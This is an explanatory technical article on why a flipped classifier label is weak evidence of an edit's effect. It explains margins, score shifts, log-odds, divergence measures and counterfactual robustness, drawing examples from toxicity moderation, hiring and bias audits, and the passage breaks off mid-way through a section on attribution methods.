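# Telling large effects from marginal ones when an edit flips a classifier's prediction

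## What a flip records and what it leaves out

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as spam and not spam for emails, or advance and reject for job applications. Most classifiers compute a number for the input, called the score, and compare it with a cutoff, called the threshold, to pick a label. To test whether a feature of an input matters to a classifier, people often change that feature, run the classifier again and check whether the label is different. A change in the label is called a flip. Flips are easy to collect and explain, but their strength as evidence depends on how close the score was to the threshold before the edit, which can't be determined from the two labels alone.

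### Score, threshold and margin

The classifier assigns the positive label (spam, toxic, advance) when the score $s$ is at least the threshold $t$, and the negative label otherwise. The score is often a probability. Google's machine learning lesson *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* uses two emails with spam scores of 0.99 and 0.51. The classifier labels both as spam at a threshold of 0.5, but only the first at 0.95.

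The margin is the signed difference between score and threshold, $m = s - t$. The label records only the sign of the margin, so at a threshold of 0.5 the two emails get the same label even though their margins are 0.49 and 0.01.

Comment moderation gives an everyday example. Coral, which makes commenting software for news sites, once offered a plug-in that got a toxicity score for each comment from Perspective API, a Google service. (The service stays active only until December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.) According to Coral's *Toxic Comments*, a commenter whose text scored above the default threshold of 0.8 got a warning and one chance to rewrite. The plug-in then sent the new text for scoring, published it if the score had fallen below 0.8, and otherwise held it for a moderator.

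Suppose a comment scores $s = 0.82$, and the commenter replaces one insult with a milder word. This is a counterfactual edit, which changes one chosen aspect of an input and holds the rest fixed, so an observer can see how the output responds. If the new score is $s' = 0.79$, the score shift is $d = s' - s = -0.03$. The label flips from toxic to acceptable, and the comment appears on the site.

Over a whole dataset, the flip rate is the share of edited inputs whose label changes:

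$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[y'_i \neq y_i\right]$$

Here $y_i$ and $y'_i$ are the labels of input $i$ before and after the edit, and the bracket is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. The flip rate picks up changes that accuracy can miss. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MM-SystemOneBias*, tested models that choose an answer about an image from a fixed list. Reordering the list changed 24.19% of Qwen3.8-27B's answers but lowered its accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points, because flips from wrong to right nearly cancelled flips from right to wrong.

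### The condition for a flip

After the edit the margin is $m + d$. The label flips when $m$ and $m + d$ lie on opposite sides of the threshold, which gives two cases:

- If the input starts with the positive label ($m \geq 0$), it flips when $d < -m$.
- If it starts with the negative label ($m < 0$), it flips when $d \geq |m|$.

To flip the prediction, the shift has to point toward the threshold and be larger in size than the margin. The two inequalities differ slightly because a score exactly on the threshold gets the positive label. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) uses the same rule for image classifiers, where the edit changes one component of the model's internal representation of a picture. The method computes the step that would land exactly on the boundary, and an edit in the right direction crosses if it is at least that long.

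A flip therefore shows only the minimum change in score. If an edit changes a comment's label from toxic to acceptable, the score fell by more than its margin above the threshold, possibly by far more. If the label stays toxic, we know only that the score did not fall that far. It may have fallen by less, stayed the same, or risen by any amount, since moving away from the threshold never changes the label.

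Neither limit can be calculated without the margin. Someone who sees only the labels can tell from a flip which way the score moved (down, if the label went from toxic to acceptable) but not how far. If the label didn't change, they can't tell the direction or the size of the shift.

*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) criticises a test of language models' explanations that counts an inserted word as relevant only if the model's top label changes. Under this test, an insertion that moves the probability of a class from 49% to 51% counts as relevant, but one that moves it from 1% to 49% does not. With two classes and a threshold of 50%, the first input had a margin of −1 point, so a shift of 2 points flipped the label. The second had a margin of −49 points, so a shift of 48 points left it one point short. The shift that failed to flip the label was 24 times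 as large as the one that succeeded, and the contrast is wider still on a log-odds scale, which stretches differences near 0 and 1.

### Four combinations of flip and shift

Real scores produce the same pattern. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, ran a toxicity model on sentences that differ only in the celebrity they mention. "I hate Justin Timberlake" scored 0.90, and the same sentence scored 0.80 with Katy Perry, 0.74 with Taylor Swift and 0.69 with Rihanna. If a site set its threshold at 0.7, swapping one name for another could shift the score by a little or a lot, and either size of shift could occur with or without a flip.

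| Name swap | Score | Margin before | Shift | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timberlake to Rihanna | 0.90 to 0.69 | 0.20 | −0.21 | flips |
| Swift to Rihanna | 0.74 to 0.69 | 0.04 | −0.05 | flips |
| Timberlake to Swift | 0.90 to 0.74 | 0.20 | −0.16 | stays toxic |
| Perry to Swift | 0.80 to 0.74 | 0.10 | −0.06 | stays toxic |

Prabhakaran and colleagues provide some basis for calling a shift large or small. Across four sets of online comments, they found that a sentence's highest and lowest toxicity scores under different names differed by an average of 0.10 to 0.12, depending on the set. Shifts of 0.16 and 0.21 are above that range, and shifts of 0.05 and 0.06 are well below it.

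Changing Swift to Rihanna causes a marginal flip, in which the score shifts only slightly but the input's margin was even smaller. Almost any edit that lowered the score a little would also have flipped the label, but an auditor who looks only at labels could conclude that the name had a strong effect. Changing Timberlake to Swift moves the score three times as far without changing the label, so the same auditor would record that the name made no difference.

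In the other two rows the label and the shift agree, but people can over-read them too. The swap from Timberlake to Rihanna flipped the label here, but it may not flip other toxic comments. Even with the same shift, a comment that started at 0.95 would end at 0.74 and stay toxic. The swap between Perry and Swift did not flip the label, but the same drop of 0.06 would flip any comment that starts between 0.70 and 0.76.

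The final score doesn't distinguish large effects from marginal ones. Both flips in the table end at 0.69, but one score fell by 0.21 and the other by 0.05.

Large shifts without flips are common enough to matter in practice. Li and colleagues measured how far the probability of the original answer moved when an edit left the answer unchanged. For the eight models built specifically for such decisions, the average shift ranged from 2.92 percentage points when the researchers changed the option labels to 8.97 points when they added a sentence that contradicted the image. With the contradicting sentence, the probability moved by 10 points or more for about 32% of the unchanged answers, and a count of flips would record all of these as no effect.

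### A small margin does not make the effect small

Inputs near the threshold flip easily, but some of those flips come from large shifts in score, so they should not all be discounted. If the threshold is 0.7, a comment that scores 0.71 flips whether an edit lowers its score to 0.69 or to 0.10. The margin is 0.01 and the labels are the same in both cases, but the second shift is about thirty times as large. A small margin means only that a small shift would have been enough to flip the label, so the score after the edit is needed to tell how large the shift actually was.

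In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) trained a simple classifier on US census records, treated a high predicted income as a decision to advance a job applicant, and then rescored each person with sex, race and age group set to the values of the advantaged group. About 8% of decisions flipped. Barach then measured how well different rankings picked out the flipped decisions, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking by closeness to the threshold scored 0.883, while ranking by the size of the score shift scored 0.963.

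The comparison is partly circular because the same two scores define both the shift and the flip, so 0.963 is not independent proof that the shift measures bias. The comparison does illustrate that neither quantity is sufficient alone. An applicant far below the threshold can lose many points to protected attributes and be rejected either way, while an applicant just below it can flip on very few points. Barach also points out that closeness alone is not evidence of bias, since an applicant may be a borderline case for reasons unrelated to sex, race or age. A flip also doesn't have to be a near miss. One applicant in the audit went from a score of 28.1 and a rejection to 66.3 and an offer to advance.

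### Where flips serve as evidence

Bias audits are probably the most familiar use of flip counts. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) reports an audit of 11 language models that posed each decision twice, with one detail swapped, and recorded only whether the answer changed. Swapping signals of authority, such as an analyst's credentials, flipped 5.8% of decisions on average, changes of framing flipped 5.0%, and demographic changes flipped 2.2%. These rates are a fair measure of how often decisions changed, which is what matters to the people affected. Using them to rank how strongly each kind of detail sways the models also requires assuming that the three sets of test cases were similarly far from the decision threshold, which flips alone cannot confirm.

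Some audits report more than the flip rate. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) also gives the average score shift. A flip there means that a candidate enters or leaves the shortlist.

Tests of explanations, like the one Siegel and colleagues criticised, use a flip to decide which features a truthful explanation ought to mention. In a counterfactual explanation, the flip is itself the explanation. For example, a rejected borrower might learn that the bank would have approved the loan at a slightly higher income. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) defines such an explanation as the smallest change to the input that produces a different output. Finding the smallest change doesn't require going much past the threshold. *Trustworthy Machine Learning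 through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, notes that the best solutions often lie close to the boundary and are unstable, so that a small change in the input or a retrained model can undo them. The original input may still have started far from the boundary, in which case the shift was large even though the edited input barely crossed it.

Safety evaluations of language models also count flips. In many of them, a model acting as a judge reads a written policy and a record of what an AI agent did, then returns a verdict of safe or unsafe. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) reworded the policy without changing its meaning and found that up to 9.1% of verdicts flipped, beyond the flips that occur when the identical prompt runs twice. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one flipped between 32% and 71% of verdicts. The judges in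 this study return only a verdict, so there is no margin to report with each flip. Some safety classifiers also return scores, such as OpenAI's moderation model, which gives one for each category of harm along with its yes-or-no flags (OpenAI, *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers*, 2026). Anyone can measure the shift in those scores directly by running the model on an input before and after an edit.

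## Measuring the score shift and the margin

The shift is the score after an edit minus the score before it, and how large it looks depends on the units. The shift from 1% to 49% in the previous section is 24 times as large as the one from 49% to 51% in percentage points, but 57 times as large in log-odds. Classifiers with many classes allow several more measures, some of which discard the direction of the change. The margin can be compared with the shift only if both are in the same units.

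### Percentage points and log-odds

The log-odds, or logit, of a probability $p$ is the natural logarithm of the odds:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The log-odds of $p$ is 0 when $p$ is 0.5, positive above that and negative below, and it has no upper or lower limit. Probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 have log-odds of −0.04 and 0.04, so going from one to the other is a shift of 0.08. A probability of 0.01 has log-odds of −4.60, so going from 0.01 to 0.49 is a shift of 4.56.

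A log-odds shift of $d$ multiplies the odds by $e^d$, whatever the odds were before. A shift of 1.0 makes them about 2.7 times as large. *Forbidden Facts* (2023), a study of competing objectives in the language model Llama 2, measures the effects of interventions as log-odds shifts and gives an extreme example of a large shift that barely changes the probability. Raising a word's probability from 99% to 99.9999% adds less than one percentage point, but the model's logit for that word has to rise by 9.22.

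Equal shifts in log-odds give unequal shifts in probability because the curve that connects the two is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. Its slope is

$$\frac{dp}{d\operatorname{logit}(p)} = p(1-p)$$

which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$, about 0.05 at 0.95 and about 0.01 at 0.99. A shift of 0.1 in log-odds therefore moves a probability of 0.5 by 2.5 percentage points, one of 0.95 by about half a point, and one of 0.99 by a tenth of a point. (The slope gives a good approximation only for small shifts. For larger ones it is safer to convert both scores and subtract.)

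Percentage points are the better measure when an edit's consequences are proportional to the probability. An insurer that charges in proportion to predicted risk changes its price by the same amount whether an edit moves the risk from 0.1% to 1% or from 50% to 50.9%, although the first is a much larger shift in log-odds. Log-odds are better for measuring how strongly the edited feature affected the model, especially across inputs with different starting scores. In logistic regression, changing a feature by a fixed amount shifts the log-odds equally on every input, while the shift in percentage points depends on the starting probability. In a neural network, the same edit can shift the log-odds by different amounts on different inputs, but the last step also converts unbounded numbers into probabilities, so a given log-odds shift still changes the probability less near 0 and 1.

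Log-odds have a practical weakness when scores are close to 0 or 1. If a service rounds its scores to two decimals, a reported 0.99 can mean anything from 0.985 to 0.995, a range of 1.1 in log-odds, and a reported 1.00 has no finite log-odds. A change from 0.0001 to 0.001 also counts as a shift of 2.3, though few decisions would depend on it.

The choice of scale affects how the shifts rank by size, but not which edits flip the label, provided that the threshold is converted to the new scale too. For example, a probability threshold of 0.7 becomes 0.85 in log-odds, and the same edits cross it.

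### Distances between distributions

With three or more classes, an edit can take probability from one class and spread it over several others, so the shift for a single class tells only part of the story. Total variation distance adds up all the changes and halves the sum:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |P(k) - Q(k)|$$

Here $P$ and $Q$ are the probabilities over the classes $k$ before and after the edit. The result ranges from 0 to 1 and equals the amount of probability that moved between classes. With two classes, it is the size of the change in either class's probability. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) uses this measure to compare the word probabilities that the same language model produces under two versions of the low-level code that runs it.

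Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence weighs ratios of probabilities instead of differences:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_k P(k)\,\ln\frac{P(k)}{Q(k)}$$

It has no upper limit, and swapping $P$ and $Q$ usually changes the answer. Jensen–Shannon divergence removes both inconveniences by comparing each distribution with their midpoint $M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M)$$

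With base-2 logarithms, the Jensen-Shannon divergence lies between 0 and 1. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) apply both divergences to the answers of language models. In their example of a shift without a flip, the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85.

The table works out each measure for four changes in a two-class problem, with KL in natural logarithms and Jensen–Shannon in base 2.

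| Probability before and after | Log-odds shift | Total variation | KL | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 to 0.51 | +0.08 | 0.02 | 0.0008 | 0.0003 |
| 0.95 to 0.85 | −1.21 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 to 0.49 | +4.56 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| 0.99 to 0.999999 | +9.22 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.005 |

The measures differ most on the change from 0.99 to 0.999999, which is the largest of the four in log-odds and the smallest in total variation.

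*The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) gives a formula that explains the disagreement. For small changes, KL equals half the variance of the logit changes, with each class weighted by its probability. If a language model splits its prediction evenly between "cup" and "glass", pushing those two logits apart changes the prediction a good deal. The same push between two words that the model considers very unlikely changes it hardly at all. With two classes and a log-odds shift of $d$, the formula reduces to

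$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)\,d^2$$

so KL discounts shifts near 0 and 1 by the same factor $p(1-p)$ that flattens the probability curve. For the change from 0.49 to 0.51 it gives 0.0008, which matches the table.

These distances measure how far a score moves, but not in which direction. Suppose an auditor changes "he" to "she" in a set of job applications. The average total variation is 0.10 if every score falls by 10 percentage points, and it is also 0.10 if half the scores fall by 10 points and the other half rise by 10. The first result is a systematic penalty, while the second might be just erratic behaviour, and only the signed average (−0.10 in the first case, 0 in the second) distinguishes them. Yang and colleagues use a regression to recover the direction. They code the edit as +1 in one direction (male to female, say) and −1 in the other, then estimate how much the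 output changes with that code.

Dropping the sign is sometimes the right choice. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which looks for the parts of a network that perform a given task, lists as a limitation of logit differences that they can change in either direction. Large changes in opposite directions can cancel and leave the average near zero, which KL avoids. For an audit, it seems best to report both a signed mean and an unsigned one.

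### A signed shift in practice: the discrimination score

*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023), an early large audit of a language model, measured signed log-odds shifts instead of counting flips. It tested Anthropic's Claude 2.0 on 70 decision scenarios, such as approving a loan, granting parole or making a job offer. The team filled each scenario with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial categories, which made 9,450 prompts. A language model had written the scenarios as yes-or-no questions, and the team checked them by hand and rejected any in which "yes" was not clearly a good outcome for the person described. This kept the meaning of a shift's sign the same across scenarios.

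For each prompt they recorded the model's probabilities for the words "yes" and "no", rescaled them to sum to 1, and took the log-odds of "yes". They then used a regression to estimate how much each demographic attribute moved the log-odds relative to a 60-year-old white man, while allowing for differences between scenarios. This estimate, which they call the discrimination score, is 0 if the attribute makes no difference, positive if the model favours the group and negative if it disfavours the group. Subtracting the baseline group's average log-odds from each other group's average is much simpler and gave very similar results. The scores were positive for women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and negative for people over 60.

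To help readers interpret the discrimination score, Tamkin and colleagues point out that a score of +1.0 raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.73. The same score raises 0.95 only to 0.98, and 0.05 to 0.13. If the decision threshold is 0.5, a shift of +1.0 flips the outcome only for people whose probability was between 0.27 and 0.5, so the number of changed decisions depends on how many people are in that range. The discrimination score is designed to measure the size of the attribute's effect without including the margins, which are the distances between people's probabilities and the threshold.

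Averaging log-odds has a cost that is easy to overlook. Take two scenarios, one in which an attribute makes no difference and another in which it lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.999 to 0.99. The average shift is −1.16, about the size of a shift that would take 0.5 to 0.24, yet neither applicant comes anywhere near a refusal. A few scenarios with extreme probabilities can therefore dominate the mean, and anyone who uses such a score should look at the shifts scenario by scenario as well. (A further question is whether shifts of this size exceed what harmless rewording produces, and Yang and colleagues have since re-analysed the benchmark with that comparison.)

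### Comparing shifts across models

A logit shift of 2.0 is twice as large as a shift of 1.0 within one model, but the same comparison may not hold between models. If one classifier's logits are double another's, the two assign the same label to every input at a probability threshold of 0.5, yet every edit produces a shift twice as large in the first. An auditor who compared the raw shifts would wrongly conclude that the first model was twice as sensitive.

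A single logit has no fixed zero point either. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* notes that adding the same constant to every class's logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A rise in one class's logit may therefore not raise its probability, so only differences between logits are safe to interpret.

One of two common ways to put models on the same footing is calibration, which adjusts the scores until a predicted 80% comes true about 80% of the time. The simplest version divides all logits by one number, called the temperature. *DevBench* (2024), a benchmark that compares the answers of vision-and-language models with those of people, similarly fits a temperature, because a model's logits may not share a scale with human responses. It chooses the temperature that minimizes the KL divergence between the model's distribution and the human one, and reports the divergence that remains.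 The temperature corrects the general level of confidence, so the remaining divergence reflects which answers the model prefers and by how much relative to one another.

The other way is to divide each shift by the standard deviation of the model's log-odds over a set of ordinary inputs. Unlike calibration, this doesn't require correct answers. A shift of 0.5 is half a standard deviation in a model whose scores have a standard deviation of 1, and a tenth of one in a model whose scores have a standard deviation of 5. Both models need to run on the same inputs because the spread depends on them. On an easy dataset, for example, most scores are extreme, so the spread is wide and every shift looks small.

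### Three units for the margin

The margin in score units is the difference $s - t$ from the previous section. If a comment has a toxicity score of 0.82 and the threshold is 0.8, the margin is 0.02, or 0.13 in log-odds.

With several classes there is usually no fixed threshold, because the classifier picks the class with the highest score. The margin is then the gap between the two highest logits,

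$$g = h_y - h_{y'}$$

where $y$ is the predicted class and $y'$ the runner-up. The gap equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so with two classes it is the log-odds again. The probability of the top class is a poor substitute. A prediction with probabilities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 has a gap of only 0.25. If the top class has 0.45 and eleven others have 0.05 each, the gap is 2.2, and the label is much harder to flip even though the winning probability is the same. For the label to change, some class has to gain at least $g$ on the leader. It need not be the runner-up, but any other class has more ground to make up.

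Neither of these margins tells how much the input has to change. Modern classifiers often work in two stages: an encoder turns the image or text into a long list of numbers, called a representation or embedding, and a small final layer, the head, assigns the label. The boundary is then a surface in the space of representations, and one can ask how far away it is. Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, estimate the distance for a representation $z$ as

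$$d_{\mathrm{bd}}(z) \approx \frac{|g(z)|}{\lVert \nabla_z g(z) \rVert + \varepsilon}$$

The gradient $\nabla_z g$ gives the direction in which the gap changes fastest, and its length is the rate of change per unit of movement. Dividing the gap by that rate gives the distance at which the gap would reach zero. The tiny constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. If two inputs both have a gap of 2.0 logits, but the gradient has length 4 at the first and 0.5 at the second, the boundary is about 0.5 units from the first and 4 units from the second.

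That is the distance along the shortest route, which an actual edit rarely takes. If an edit changes one particular feature, the relevant distance is the one along that feature's direction. For a linear classifier with score $w^\top z + b$ and an edit along the direction $v$, *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* gives the step that lands exactly on the boundary as

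$$\delta^{\star} = -\frac{w^\top z + b}{w^\top v}$$

When the classifier is barely sensitive to the feature, $w^\top v$ is close to zero, so the required step is very large, even for an input that is very close to the boundary in another direction.

Both formulas treat the classifier as linear, at least locally, but real classifiers can be far from linear. The same work used its formula to predict which edits would flip a classifier that tells fireboats from lifeboats, then rendered the edited images and ran the real classifier on them. For one feature, which an automatic tool had labelled "hertfordshire", the formula predicted 309 flips, but only 4 were confirmed, meaning that the real classifier changed its label and the feature moved as intended. For a feature representing the boat's water jet, 92 of 444 were confirmed. Some of the failures come from converting the edited representation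 back into an image, so these figures don't test the approximation alone. They are still a good reason to use estimated distances to choose which edits to try, and to measure the shift itself on the real model.

### The shift-to-margin ratio

Once shift and margin are in the same units, it is tempting to combine them into one number. The shift-to-margin ratio is

$$r = -\frac{d}{m}$$

with the minus sign so that movement toward the threshold counts as positive. When $r$ is above 1 the label flips. When it lies between 0 and 1, the score moved toward the threshold but stopped short, and when it is negative, the score moved away. (A ratio of exactly 1 puts the score on the threshold, where the tie rule decides.) Doubling all logits of a classifier with its threshold at 0 doubles both $d$ and $m$ and leaves $r$ alone, so the ratio also avoids the problem of comparing models whose scores have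 different scales.

It is still a bad measure of an edit's strength, as the celebrity names from the previous section show. The threshold is again 0.7, and the log-odds column treats the toxicity scores as probabilities.

| Name swap | Margin before | Shift | Shift in log-odds | Ratio | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timberlake to Rihanna | 0.20 | −0.21 | −1.40 | 1.05 | flips |
| Swift to Rihanna | 0.04 | −0.05 | −0.25 | 1.25 | flips |
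| Timberlake to Swift | 0.20 | −0.16 | −1.15 | 0.80 | stays toxic |
| Perry to Swift | 0.10 | −0.06 | −0.34 | 0.60 | stays toxic |

The swap with the smallest shift has the highest ratio. Changing Swift to Rihanna moved the score a quarter as much as changing Timberlake to Rihanna did, and its ratio is higher only because the sentence started so close to the threshold.

The ratio of shift to margin has no upper limit. A shift of 0.02 gives a ratio of 2 if the margin was 0.01, 20 if it was 0.001 and 200 if it was 0.0001, while a shift of 0.50 on an input with a margin of 0.45 gives only 1.1. This distorts averages most, because one or two inputs almost on the threshold can outweigh thousands of others. A median is safer than a mean, but it still mixes two quantities with different causes. The shift depends on the edit and the model, whereas the margin existed before the edit.

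The ratio does show, more narrowly, how much of the score shift was needed to flip the prediction. At $r = 1.05$ nearly all of it was needed, and a slightly weaker edit would have failed. At $r = 20$ a twentieth of the shift would have been enough, so many unrelated edits could probably have flipped the prediction too. A high ratio on a small shift is therefore a useful warning that the flip was marginal, as long as the shift and the margin are reported with it.

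### When a search produced the flip

So far the edit was fixed in advance and the flip, if it came, was a result. Counterfactual explanations usually work the other way round: a program keeps changing the input until the label changes. Gemou and colleagues write the ideal version as an optimisation problem, to find the nearest representation with a different label:

$$z' = \arg\min_{z'} \lVert z' - z \rVert \quad \text{such that} \quad f(z') \neq f(z)$$

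The smallest edit that flips a prediction moves the input just past the decision boundary, so a search that comes close to finding it produces a score shift almost equal to the original margin. At a threshold of 0.5, inputs that scored 0.51 and 0.99 both end just below 0.5. Their shifts are about 0.01 and 0.49, and the ratio of shift to margin is close to 1 in both cases. The shift and the ratio therefore add no information beyond the margin. The new information is in the size of the edit, such as how far the representation moved, how many words changed, or how much more income a loan applicant would need.

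The overshoot past the boundary cannot exceed the shift from the search's last step, since the label had not flipped before that step. Small steps therefore keep the overshoot small, but searches over text take large ones. In *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026), a language model rewrites a text, a classifier checks the label, and the loop stops at the first flip or after five rounds of refinement. On film reviews, the largest of the three language models needed 0.01 rounds of refinement on average, so the first rewrite nearly always flipped the label. The overshoot in these cases could be anything up to the shift from an entire rewrite, so the final score is still worth recording.

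Searching for the smallest edit also works poorly on inputs that start near the boundary. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, give the example of a face that a classifier places right between "smiling" and "serious". The smallest edit that flips the label may be a faint mixture of unrelated pixels, and they argue that a decisive change to one feature, such as the mouth, explains more. The smallest edit produces only a marginal flip here, and the pixels it changes are weak evidence of what the classifier normally uses.

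Gemou and colleagues used a search to compare pretrained encoders for images, text and image–text pairs. They froze each encoder and trained a linear head on top. The search started at the representation of each test example and moved step by step toward the runner-up class, staying within a fixed distance of the starting point. It stopped when the label changed or it ran out of steps. They recorded the share of examples that flipped, the average distance moved and the number of steps.

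Models with nearly equal accuracy differed widely in how often the search found a flip. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, two models differed by 0.01 in accuracy but by 65 percentage points in how often a flip was found. On film reviews, two language encoders with the same accuracy to two decimals differed by 19 points. Accuracy depends only on which side of the boundary each example falls, so it doesn't measure how far the examples are from the boundary.

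The 65-point figure needs some caution because some of the gap may come from differences in scale between encoders. The radius and step size were the same for all models on a dataset, in the raw units of each encoder's representation, but two encoders can differ in scale, just as two sets of logits can. If one encoder spreads its representations over a space ten times as wide, a fixed radius covers much less of it.

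A second experiment avoids that difficulty by keeping the encoder fixed and retraining only the head from different random starting points. For film reviews with the BERT encoder, flip success varied by 33 percentage points between heads, while accuracy was the same to two decimal places. For one model that combined film posters and plot summaries, success varied by 59 points and accuracy by 2. Success varied much less for other combinations, in some cases by only 6 or 10 points. The representations were identical across heads, but the steps are still not perfectly comparable, because with a linear head each step is proportional to the size of the head's weights. An auditor's report of how easily a model's decisions flip therefore partly reflects chance differences between training runs.

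Gemou and colleagues also separated flips by where they ended up. For each flipped representation, they measured the distance to nearby real examples of the new class (the twentieth nearest in the main experiments). A supported flip ends close to such examples, while an unsupported flip crosses the boundary into a region with few or none, so little data supports the new label. On most datasets, supported flips rose and fell with overall success, and chest X-rays produced more failures and fewer supported flips than the rest. Distance to the boundary was a much better predictor of which searches would succeed than accuracy or training loss, and adding the distance to real examples improved the prediction further. Even a supported flip is still a point in the encoder's space and may not correspond to a realistic image or sentence.

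### Whether the flip survives in a second model

If a flip only just crosses one model's boundary, a slightly different model may not reproduce it. One way to check this is to run the edited input through a second model that has learned the same task. Bender and colleagues start the second model from different random weights and train it to imitate the first model's outputs, a method called distillation. They then measure the share of flips that also occur in the second model.

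The results varied widely between search methods. On a task of recognising blond hair in photographs of faces, FastDiME flipped 75% of the images, but only 52.3% of those flips carried over, or about 39% of all images. Bender and colleagues' own method flipped 91%, and 97.8% of those flips carried over. In a harder version of a smile-detection task, the team planted a copyright tag in the photographs as a misleading cue. DiME would rank among the best methods there by flip rate alone, since it flipped 88.5% of the images, but only 12.4% of those flips carried over.

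A flip can fail this check for two reasons. The edit may move the input only slightly past the first model's boundary, and not far enough to cross the second model's. Or it may exploit a quirk of the first model's weights, in which case the first model's score could shift by a very large amount. We can distinguish these cases by comparing the scores from both models. If the second model's score came close to flipping its prediction, that suggests the edit only just crossed the first model's boundary. If the second model's score hardly moved, that suggests a quirk.

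Passing the check is weaker evidence than it looks, because some meaningless patterns fool every model trained on the same data. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* states this limitation and gives an example of it. On blond hair, edits from an older method flipped both models for 96.5% of images, often by painting masks and textures over the faces. The newer method in that work managed 58.9%. When the researchers used each set of edited images to retrain a flawed classifier, however, the older method removed 23.4% of the classifier's remaining error and the newer one 35.5%. (The figure for the older method comes from a single run.)

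For text, Wang and colleagues took rewrites that their search had tuned against BERT and tested them on RoBERTa, a related model with its own weights. When the smallest language model rewrote news articles, 78.4% of the rewrites changed BERT's label and 55.2% changed RoBERTa's. These are separate flip rates over all the texts, so they do not measure how many of BERT's flips also occurred in RoBERTa. In one of their settings RoBERTa's rate was higher than BERT's, 65.4% against 58.0%, so RoBERTa must have flipped on some texts where BERT had not. Calculating a survival rate requires checking whether each rewrite that flipped the first model also flips the second.

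The choice of second model matters because a counterfactual can survive one kind of model change but not another. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, generated counterfactuals for small neural networks on four tabular datasets and tested each one against eight kinds of changed model, with 25 examples of each kind. One of their methods was a standard search with no safeguard against model changes. On a breast cancer dataset, 96% of its counterfactuals survived small random changes to the network's parameters, but only 50% survived when the researchers retrained the network from a new random start.

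Retraining from a new start changed an average of 4.6% of ordinary test predictions across the four datasets, yet half of the counterfactuals failed on one dataset. This suggests that the failures came from where the search had put the counterfactuals. Most ordinary inputs are far from the boundary, where retrained models agree, but the search was designed to stop in the narrow zone where they disagree. A survival rate therefore means little unless the report also states what changed between the two models. Small parameter changes altered only 0.95% of test predictions, so surviving them is an easy test.

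Some newer search methods deliberately leave a margin between the edited input and the decision boundary. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) places the edited input deep inside the target class to guard against later shifts of the boundary. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) requires a minimum average probability across a group of models, and users can raise this minimum to move the edited input farther past the boundary. The added robustness requires larger edits. In Kostrzewa and Zięba's tests, the most robust method always made the largest edits.

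The buffer also changes how to read the score shift. If a search has to reach a probability of 0.8 when the threshold is 0.5, an input that starts at 0.45 will shift by at least 0.35. Of that, 0.05 is the input's margin and 0.30 is the buffer the user chose. A large shift from such a search is therefore not evidence that the edited features strongly influence the model, and the size of the edit is again the quantity to look at.

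## Comparing the attribution of the edited feature with the margin

An attribution is an explanation method's estimate of how much of a score comes from one feature of the input, such as a word, a pixel or an applicant's income. A score shift is measured by running the model on the edited input. Some attribution methods split the score into parts that add up, so each part is in the same units as the margin. One can then ask whether a feature contributes more than the margin, and so whether removing it should flip the label.

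### Attributions that add up to the score

Integrated gradients and Shapley values both compare an input with a baseline that represents the absence of information, such as a black image. They divide the difference in the classifier's score among the input's features.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients, which turns the baseline into the input step by step and tracks how the score responds. The attribution of feature $i$ is

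$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the score as a function of the input, $x$ is the input, $x'$ is the baseline, and $x_i$ and $x'_i$ are their values for feature $i$. $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The formula averages the derivative, which is the rate at which the score changes with feature $i$, over the straight line from baseline to input, then multiplies that average by the total change in the feature.

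Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's earnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the popular method SHAP on them. Imagine revealing the features to the model one at a time and noting how much the score rises when feature $i$ arrives. The Shapley value is the average rise over every possible order:

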